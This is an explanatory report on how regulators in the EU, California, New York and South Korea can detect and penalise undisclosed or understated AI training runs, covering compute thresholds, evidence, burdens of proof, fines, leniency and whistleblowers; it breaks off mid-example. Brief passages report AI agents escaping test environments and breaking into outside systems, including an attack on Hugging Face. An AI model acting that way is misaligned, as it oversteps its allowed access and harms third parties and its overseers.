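# Enforcing the disclosure of AI training runs: penalties and the evidence they require

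## What is disclosed about a training run, and who else knows about it

Some laws require AI developers to disclose models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Examples include the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. Both laws rely mainly on developers' own reports. A developer that hides a model or understates its size may escape duties that its competitors have to meet. To penalise the developer, a regulator has to discover the failure and then prove it, and people disagree about how much of the proof should come from outside the company.

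### Training runs and compute thresholds

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that produces those parameters from data. The computer passes huge quantities of text, images or other material through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters. Engineers measure the size of a run by its training compute, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

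Compute differs from a chip's speed, which is the number of FLOP the chip can perform per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in a week, and more in practice, because chips in a real run work at only part of their maximum speed.

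A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold is as capable as the most advanced models and may therefore pose "systemic" risks, which are large enough to affect public safety or society as a whole. SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, also used 10^26.

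Legislators use compute because they want to identify the most capable models early, and a developer can estimate compute before a run begins, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler point to scaling laws, the statistical regularities by which models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors. Fewer errors tend to mean greater capability, which can mean greater risk. A high compute threshold also spares universities and small firms, because large runs are expensive. On an optimistic assumption about 2024 rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips' time costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26.

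None of these correlations is tight. Techniques that developers apply after the main run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler therefore defend thresholds only as a first filter for choosing which models to inspect more closely. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues also want to use compute to identify the most advanced models. They think the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP now catches too many older models, however, and recommend raising it to 10^26.

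Whatever its level, a threshold makes a company's legal position depend on a single number, and the company itself calculates that number.

### What the developer has to disclose

In the EU, the developer must notify the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". This deadline comes from the Commission's *Article 52* page, which carries the text as of July 2026. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notification includes the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the developer arrived at it. Because companies allocate chips before a large run starts, the developer should estimate the compute at that point and, if the estimate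 exceeds the threshold, notify the Commission before training ends, under the same guidelines. The technical documentation that the AI Office can request must also state the compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, according to the annex reproduced in *AI Act Documents*.

The EU figure includes the main run, fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), and the computation that generates private synthetic data, even data the developer later throws away. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains another model on the parent's outputs.

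California requires far less information about the run. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the 10^26 operations, but the transparency report that a developer must publish on releasing a model need not include a compute figure. The report covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A model that never leaves the company needs no such report, although developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Hiding a run in California will therefore usually mean leaving out a required document, while in the EU it can also mean reporting a wrong figure.

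### Four ways a disclosure can fail

A developer might not report a run at all. If the run is far above the threshold, ignorance is hard to believe, because nobody spends tens of millions of dollars on chip time without a plan. An honest mistake is quite possible near the threshold. For example, a team that forgets to count the compute behind its synthetic data might put a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the Commission's method gives 1.1 × 10^25. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the main run, contrary to the EU approach.

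A report can also arrive late. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final large run begins that it will exceed the threshold. If a company waits until release to report the run, the regulator loses its time to prepare. But a developer may also extend a run that it expected to stay below the threshold, or add a round of fine-tuning, and notice some days later that it has crossed the threshold. Any dispute will then be about when the company knew, and the evidence will come more from budgets and internal messages than from chips.

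A false figure is harder to judge, because the guidelines allow developers to use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported value. If a developer estimates 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the true total is 1.02 × 10^25, the error is within the margin but the model is over the threshold. The developer should still find out, since the European Commission also expects it to monitor its usage during training and document its assumptions. Those documents would later show whether a wrong figure was a poor estimate or a lie. An understatement by a factor of three is far outside the margin and would be much harder to explain.

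The remaining kind of failure is a true figure given in a misleading context. EU law allows a developer to argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The developer could state the compute exactly but include only test results that make the model look weak. If the Commission accepts the argument and later learns that the information was substantially incomplete or misleading, it can reverse its decision. Selecting results this way is hard to do by accident, but a developer can also mislead innocently. If it follows the rule on distillation, it will correctly report a low figure for a model that owes much of its ability to a larger parent model. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A wrong compute figure would therefore breach that rule only if it were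 part of a prohibited statement about catastrophic risk or its management.

### Who holds evidence of a run

Regulators have no instrument that measures training compute from outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed existing rules, including the AI Act, and found that none had established an independent technical way to check reported compute or to confirm that developers had disclosed the relevant runs. A large run does, however, leave traces with several parties:

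- The developer has the logs, the model's design, the amount of training data and the internal plans, and is the only party with the whole picture.
- Its employees may know that a run took place, roughly how large it was and what managers decided about reporting it.
- A cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power in its data centres, knows which customer used how many chips and for how long, and holds technical data from which it could estimate the size of a run.
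- A chip supplier knows how many chips of which type it sold and to whom, but not what the buyer computed with them.
- A data-centre operator knows what equipment is on the site and how much power and cooling it uses, and could also keep a register of the work that the machines do, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes.
- The power company sees how much electricity the site draws and when, which can reveal heavy use but cannot by itself separate training from answering customers' questions.

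How much these third-party records help depends on whether the developer reported the run. The regulator can compare a reported figure with a cloud bill, but it must first find out that an unreported run exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides this search into two problems: finding undeclared work on known computing clusters and finding undeclared clusters. Cloud records and workload registers help with known clusters, while chip sales and electricity use are more promising for finding unknown ones.

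Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so the developer, cloud provider and operator may be the same company. The remaining outsiders are then the chip supplier and the power company, which know the least about the computation itself. The released model can also provide a clue. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, but this can only raise suspicion, because a better training method would also improve performance.

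Even good outside records leave gaps. A cloud provider might show that a customer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a quarter, but its bill will not show how much of that went into failed experiments, which the EU figure leaves out, or what the customer's managers believed. A regulator has to rely on the developer's own papers or staff for these facts. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents when they report violations of the statute, and it leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else.

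Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act gives the authorities power to obtain cloud providers' data, and they expect some providers to resist in order to protect their clients' confidentiality. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in the state's statute each year, it must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

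### Burden, standard and corroboration

Finding evidence and proving a violation are different tasks. Lawyers use three terms for the rules of proof, which a dispute over a rental deposit can explain. Suppose a landlord keeps part of the deposit, saying the tenant broke a window, and the tenant denies it.

The party with the burden of proof must prove the disputed fact, and loses if nobody proves it. If the landlord has the burden and the evidence is evenly balanced, he must return the money. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. A judge might need to find only that the tenant probably broke the window, or might need to be nearly certain. Corroboration is independent evidence that supports other evidence. A neighbour who saw the tenant's football go through the glass corroborates the landlord's story, but a second letter from the landlord does not. A glazier's invoice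 corroborates it only in part, because it confirms that somebody replaced the window but not who broke it.

A legislature can set the burden of proof and the standard of proof separately. SB 53 does so in its rule on retaliation against employees who report a danger or a violation. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The burden then moves to the developer, which must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a more demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

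A corroboration rule also forbids a penalty unless independent evidence supports the first evidence, however persuasive the first is. Under such a rule, the landlord would lose without the neighbour's evidence even if the judge believed everything the landlord said. For training runs, the rule could prevent a fine based only on a developer's internal logs or only on one engineer's word.

This matters for deterrence as well as fairness. To deter a company that considers only its expected gains and losses, the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it must exceed the gain from hiding the run, such as an earlier release, lower testing costs or secrecy from competitors. That chance depends on whether the regulator notices the run and can then prove the violation. Records from cloud providers and chip suppliers can help with both. Requiring such records before any penalty can make a violation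 harder to prove, especially when a developer owns its data centres and few outsiders know what happened inside. The requirement may also protect an honest company from a fine based on a mistaken or malicious accusation. Should the law require outside evidence before punishing a violation, or use it only to help find violations?

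## The penalties in force and the proof they ask for

Authorities in both the EU and California can build a penalty case on a developer's own records, without outside evidence, if those records are convincing enough. The two systems differ in what a developer must disclose, how large the fine can be and whom an investigator can question. Only in the EU can a single training run trigger a duty to report to the regulator.

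### An undeclared run in the EU

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold, and tells nobody. Article 52 of the AI Act required it to notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at the latest.

If the Commission learns of a model that its developer did not report, it can designate it as a model with systemic risk, according to the article's text as published by the Commission. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The criteria include the model's capabilities and number of users as well as its compute, so the Commission can impose the safety duties without first proving how large the training run was. To punish the developer for not reporting the model, however, the Commission must impose a fine, and it will usually question the developer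 first.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the technical documentation, which should state the training compute, and any other information it needs to assess a developer's compliance. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending a request. The Commission describes its technical discussions with developers as "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance.

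If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The provision, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, also allows such tests for investigating systemic risks. Under the detailed procedure in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

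Even access to the model may not be enough to establish how much compute the developer used. For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. An evaluator with access to the model can count its parameters. If there are 400 billion, training on 3 trillion tokens would have taken about 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while training on 6 trillion would have taken about 1.4 × 10^25, which is above it. The evaluator cannot tell from the parameters how much data the developer used, so the Commission would still need the training logs or the records of the data.

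The Commission can next request corrective measures. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, it can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the representatives of foreign developers. That last provision does not mention the duty to notify in Article 52, so designation and a fine are the more direct remedies for a missing notification.

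### What the Commission can fine, and what it has to prove

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any developer with a turnover below €500 million, including a start-up with almost no sales. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. When setting a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the violation and any commitments the developer has made.

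The Commission can penalise a developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence can include honest mistakes, such as forgetting to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Under the Commission's guidelines that compute should be counted, and the Commission could argue that a careful company would have read them. A developer that followed the guidelines and whose estimate fell within the permitted margin would have a much better defence.

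The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act's own duties, such as the duty to notify, and also for failing to comply with a request for information, answering incorrectly, ignoring a corrective measure or refusing access for an evaluation. These violations require very different amounts of proof. To fine a developer for failing to notify, the Commission must prove that the model met the threshold and that the developer knew or should have known. A refusal to answer can be proved with little more than the Commission's request and the missed deadline. Proving that an answer is false takes more than that but less than proving a failure to notify. If the developer lists only two of the three computing clusters it used, for example, the Commission can prove that the answer is incomplete without calculating the total compute.

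It is less clear how soon a company that ignores a request would face a fine. Article 101 does not distinguish between a first request and a second, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says that the Commission would send a new request, and that the company would risk a fine only if it ignored that one too.

### Records held by cloud providers and suppliers

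Erben and colleagues were unsure whether the AI Act lets the authorities obtain cloud providers' data. When the Commission investigates a model, it can apparently ask these providers for data but cannot compel them to hand it over. Article 91 covers requests to the developer, and the 2026 implementing regulation adds no power over anyone else. Under that regulation, anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for its proceedings agrees that the accused developer may get access to them.

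A cloud provider can therefore choose to help, but it would be exposing a customer and could not cite a legal order when the customer complained. A chip supplier that shared its sales records would have the same problem.

The Commission can obtain some third-party records from the developer. For example, it can demand the developer's copies of bills issued by its cloud provider, as information necessary to assess compliance. The developer, however, decides which bills to hand over. Leaving one out is a further violation, but the Commission has to notice that it is missing, and it cannot order the cloud provider to send a complete set for comparison.

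The AI Office has stronger powers over AI systems, the products that companies build around models. According to Mondaq, a new Article 75a lets it inspect premises and conduct interviews when it investigates systems under its exclusive supervision, such as a chatbot whose developer also made the underlying model. Nobody has yet tested whether officials could use such an inspection to collect evidence about the compute used to train the model.

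### From preliminary findings to a fine

The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It lets the Commission open proceedings against a developer, although the Commission can send requests and evaluate models before doing so. To impose a fine, the Commission must first send the developer a written statement of the case against it, called the preliminary findings.

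The developer then has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more time. The reply may run to 50 pages, excluding supporting documents, and must be correct, complete and not misleading. The Commission need not consider anything that arrives late.

To prepare its defence, the developer can ask to see the Commission's file. The developer receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the developer can normally read the file without redactions if they promise not to pass on the contents. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them if disclosing it would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the defence. Neither the developer nor these advisers can see the Commission's internal papers.

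This access matters most when the compute figure depends on an assumption. Suppose the Commission calculates from usage records volunteered by a cloud provider that a run took 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. To convert chip-hours into operations, it assumed a utilisation (the share of the chips' maximum speed that the run used) of 40 per cent. The developer's experts could find that assumption in the file and use logs to show that utilisation was 28 per cent. The total would then fall to 9.1 × 10^24, below the threshold, and the accusation would be wrong even though the provider's records were genuine and independent.

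In urgent cases, the European Commission can act on less evidence. Even before it opens proceedings, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of a violation, meaning one based on evidence that would be sufficient if nobody rebutted it. The Commission must also identify a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, so an undeclared run is not enough by itself. But for a company about to release its main product, such an order could cost more than many fines, and the Commission can issue it before the developer has had the 21 days to answer preliminary findings.

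The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting on the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, on the day it stops. The five years restart whenever the Commission requests information or access to a model, invites the developer to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings, up to a total of ten years. If a developer gives a false answer in October 2026, the Commission can fine it until October 2031. A further request about the matter in June 2030 would move the deadline to June 2035, and another could extend it to October 2036 at the latest. Time spent in the Court of Justice does not count.

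The regulation does not specify when a failure to notify ends. It may continue until the developer notifies the Commission, in which case the five years would not begin while the run remained secret. Or it may end once the two weeks have passed, in which case a developer that kept the run secret for five years would be safe from a penalty. The difference matters when a developer withholds notice to avoid detection.

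Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation specifies how convincing the evidence must be or requires it to be corroborated. A developer can challenge its fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### The first requests, August to December 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq.

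The earlier date is almost certainly right. Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, as did Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler's firm also represents developers and could have seen the letters. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates to the following weekend.

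The Commission sent one group of requests to developers of the most advanced models, asking how they protect their models against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. It sent the other group, which concerned copyright, to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not responded to informal inquiries.

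Euractiv and Mondaq both put this second group at more than 30 companies. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports different figures from Virkkunen, about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright. Borak and The Star report more than 30 recipients altogether, so the figure in Euractiv and Mondaq is probably the total for both groups.

None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute. The copyright requests are the closest parallel to a hidden run, because they also began with a document that a developer should have produced and did not. But anyone can see that a public summary is missing, while people outside the company can notice a missing notification only if they already know about the run.

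The Commission later sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Virkkunen announced this in Lisbon, and ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) dates the questions to the previous Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission approached the companies in October. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that some companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

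In December, Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The planned cases concern the incidents, not the disclosure of training runs, and the Commission had not yet fined either company under Article 101.

Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to the European Council, the body of member states' leaders, from The Future Society, two other organisations and several researchers. They urge EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the Act, with evaluations, withdrawals and fines following the Commission's requests. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the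 capacity to check claims about compute.

### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the law's threshold. They must publish a transparency report only when they release the model, and they do not have to announce individual training runs. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

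A large developer that leaves out a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty does not apply to smaller developers. A start-up with little revenue but enough investors' money to pay for 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report on release, but would face no fine under this clause for failing to do so.

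The Attorney General does not have to show that a document's omission was deliberate. Intent matters indirectly for a false statement about catastrophic risk, through the good-faith exemption. A developer that redacts a published document, for example to protect trade secrets, must keep the full version for five years, which preserves some evidence for a later case.

SB 53 has no corroboration rule either, but a Californian investigator can get outside records more easily than the Commission can. The state's Government Code lets the Attorney General subpoena documents and witnesses from third parties as well as the suspected company during an investigation, so the Attorney General could order a cloud provider to produce its bills. California's difficulty comes before that stage, because under SB 53 the state receives neither notice of the run nor a compute figure to check against those bills.

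New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. According to her announcement, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General can sue them for failing to file required reports or for making false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Here too, the duties apply to developers above a threshold and do not include announcing each training run.

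South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies whose AI systems reach a compute threshold to identify and reduce risks and to report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. It applies to a company that disobeys a corrective order, so a company that hid a run would be fined only if it then ignored such an order.

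### The American proposals of 2024

The United States came closest to requiring notice of individual runs under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on planned and current training above 10^26 operations, how they protected the resulting models, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters were to report the clusters' location and capacity. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the government to collect information from industry for national defence.

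In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. An American company would have told the Bureau whether it was carrying out a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months. The Bureau would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The Defense Production Act punishes a wilful failure to provide required information with a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. Wilfulness is harder to prove than negligence, which is enough in the EU, and a careless miscalculation would probably not have counted as wilful.

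The department had already proposed a separate rule for cloud providers in January 2024. It would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report transactions that could let those customers train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The government would then have had a record of those runs from someone other than the developer, but no such record for American developers renting servers in the United States.

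On 20 January 2025, before either proposal had become a final rule, President Trump revoked the order behind the developers' reports. The cloud proposal also rested on an executive order from January 2021, which remained in place.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports a newer federal proposal, a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026. It would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the full rate, the penalty for one violation would exceed California's maximum on the fifth day.

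The table covers the main penalties in force in December 2026.

| Duty | Maximum penalty | Required state of mind | Corroboration required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: notify the Commission of a model that meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intent or negligence | No |
| EU: answer the Commission's requests correctly and completely | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intent or negligence | No |
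| California: publish a transparency report on releasing a model above 10^26 operations | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | None | No |
| California: make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | None, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | No |
| South Korea: obey a corrective order on risk management for systems above 10^26 operations | 30 million won | Intent or negligence, under the general law on administrative fines | No |

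## The case for relying on developers' own reports

A regulator could address the problem of proof by relying mainly on developers' own reports and making it risky to lie in them. The developer knows more about a run than anyone else, so its report is the cheapest and most complete source. On this view, the regulator doesn't need cloud bills or chip invoices if it has a written statement it can later use against the company, and insiders willing to contradict that statement.

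### Why a false report is risky for the company

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, argue that developers face "only weak incentives to mislead". They write about models that companies use internally, for example to do AI research, but their reasoning also fits training runs. The documents that SB 53 requires form a written record that regulators can return to if a company's claims later turn out to be incomplete or misleading.

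A developer's false report can later become evidence of what the company knew or should have known, which is usually the hardest thing for a regulator to prove. For example, a developer might report a run of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, and explain how it calculated the figure. Two years later, a copyright plaintiff might obtain the company's files through a court, including a training log that shows 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company had reported nothing, it could claim that nobody had ever worked out the total. Because it filed a figure, it must explain why that figure was a third of the true one.

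The true size of a training run is also hard to keep secret. Engineers assign the chips, accountants approve the budget, and researchers use the results to plan the next model. Any of them may later join a competitor. A manager who wants to understate a run has to deceive these people or trust all of them to keep quiet for years.

The argument is much weaker when a developer reports nothing, because there is no statement to contradict. A fixed schedule would help. If every large developer had to list its runs above the threshold each quarter, or state that there were none, hiding a run would require a new lie every three months. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar schedule for internal models, with a report every 90 days, or sooner if the models' use changes significantly. They expect fixed dates to be simpler to enforce than a duty that begins with a "significant change", which the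 developer itself has to notice. The EU's duty to notify likewise begins with an event the developer has to notice. California requires quarterly summaries of internal risk, but these do not have to list training runs.

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders can confirm little beyond what a developer chooses to disclose, and that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check. Their claim about weak incentives is a judgement about motives, and they give no figures on how often companies misreport. They also mention that developers have a motive for secrecy because competitors would like to know about a new training run long before release. They suggest giving sensitive details to regulators in confidence, which would remove that motive for honest companies but not for one that wants to avoid safety duties.

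### Logs, signatures and false statements

A regulator can check a developer's report against the company's records only if those records still exist. A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, logs which chips worked on a run and for how long, but a company may delete these logs to save storage. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies of the documents they publish with redactions for five years, but this rule doesn't cover training logs. A stricter rule would make developers keep the scheduler's logs, the measurements of utilisation and the approved budget for as long as the regulator can impose a fine.

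Waiting until a dispute to demand that a developer preserve its records can be too late, because the demand cannot restore files that have already been deleted. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attorneys general of Iowa and 15 other states then warned OpenAI to preserve its documents, including records on unreleased models, or risk court sanctions, according to Forkast.

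Someone who must sign for a compute figure has a reason to check it. The American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial reports. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report risks a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. Neither Article 52 of the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a comparable signature for training compute. Charnock and colleagues leave open whether lawyers, engineers or a dedicated team should handle the reports. For a compute figure, the signature of the person who runs the computing clusters would be stronger evidence than that of a lawyer who cannot read the logs.

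The law also needs a penalty for lying, in addition to the penalty for hiding a run. Otherwise, a developer that has decided to hide a run loses nothing by giving a false answer when the regulator asks. The EU has such a penalty for false answers to the Commission's requests, but California's ban on false statements would not normally cover a compute figure.

### Lower penalties for companies that correct themselves

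In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that an authority can reduce the penalty for violators who report themselves without weakening deterrence, as long as it sets the reduced penalty correctly.

Take a developer that faces a fine of €600 million for a hidden run and a 20 per cent chance that the Commission will discover and prove it. Its expected fine is €120 million. If the Commission charges €119 million to a developer that confesses, confessing is slightly cheaper than staying silent. A developer that is still deciding whether to break the rule now compares its gain with €119 million instead of €120 million, so the temptation has barely changed. More generally, a developer that cares only about the expected cost will confess whenever

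reduced fine < chance of being penalised × full fine.

The authority saves money because it doesn't have to investigate companies that confess, and can spend its time on the others. Companies that dislike risk are also better off with a certain fine than with a small chance of a huge one. For training runs, confession has a further benefit, because the AI Office wants information about the model more than the money.

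The discount needed to persuade a developer to confess depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. If it puts that chance at 2 per cent, its expected fine is €12 million, and only a reduced fine below that amount will persuade it to confess. A developer with billions in revenue could treat €12 million as a business expense. Leniency makes enforcement cheaper, but the risk of discovery has to come from something other than developers' own reports.

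A developer that can still get the discount after an investigation has begun will wait to see whether one begins. In cartel cases, the European Commission gives full immunity to the first company that comes forward, so each cartel member has to fear that another will confess first. But a hidden training run normally involves only one company, so the people who might report it first are that company's own employees.

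Honest developers would also benefit from a clear reduction in penalties for prompt corrections. A company that discovers a mistake in its reported figure may hesitate to correct it if doing so amounts to admitting negligence. Under Article 101, a prompt correction does not guarantee any particular reduction.

### Employees who come forward

The claim that many employees know the truth is plausible, but most people who know about wrongdoing stay silent. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed about 17 per cent of them. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap suggests that money persuades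 some people to speak, though health care differs from other industries in other ways too.

An engineer may also know how large a run was without knowing what the legal department told the Commission. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so an employee could notice that a released model is missing from it, but could not tell from the list that the company had filed a false figure. Developers could solve this by showing the filed figure to the staff who carried out the run.

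Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes a secure AI Office inbox through which engineers, contractors and compliance staff can anonymously send a report in any EU language, follow its progress and answer follow-up questions. Officials can use those questions to ask for the log behind a claim. The AI Office's other two routes require complainants to identify themselves. The general complaints tool excludes the duties of model developers under Articles 53 to 55, and the other is for companies that build products on somebody else's model.

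Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered violations of the AI Act. If an employer takes action against an employee who has made a report, it must prove that it had a legitimate reason. But an engineer working for an American developer in San Francisco will depend mainly on American law for protection.

Under SB 53, developers may not use contracts or policies to stop employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents from reporting violations or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer who only keeps the chips running is probably not among the employees SB 53 protects and would have to use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of conduct that the employee reasonably believes to be illegal.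 California does not require developers to announce training runs, so an engineer who reveals an unannounced one may not be reporting a violation.

Neither California nor the EU pays whistleblowers for such reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has paid whistleblowers who report securities violations under a 2010 law. If original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. By the end of September 2024, the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $255 million to 47 people in the previous twelve months. At the same rates, a €600 million fine for a hidden run would earn a whistleblower between €60 million and €180 million. An AI company's employee could claim an SEC award only if the company had also broken securities law, for example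 by misleading investors about the run.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would create similar awards for reporting violations of American export controls on chips. It could expose secret clusters of smuggled chips, but it would offer no award for reporting a hidden run on chips that a developer bought legally.

Rewards also attract weak or malicious accusations that officials have to sort through, and an informant whose award grows with the fine may let a violation continue so that the award increases. But anonymity alone may not be enough to persuade people to report when they risk losing their careers in a small industry.

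### What one insider can prove

Suppose an engineer sends the AI Office a scheduler log showing that 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips were used for a single run for 60 days. Each chip has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If utilisation was 40 per cent, the run used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Even at 20 per cent, which would be unusually low for a large run, the total would be just above the EU threshold. The engineer attaches an email in which a manager acknowledges the total and decides not to notify the Commission. The Commission can see from its own files that no notification arrived.

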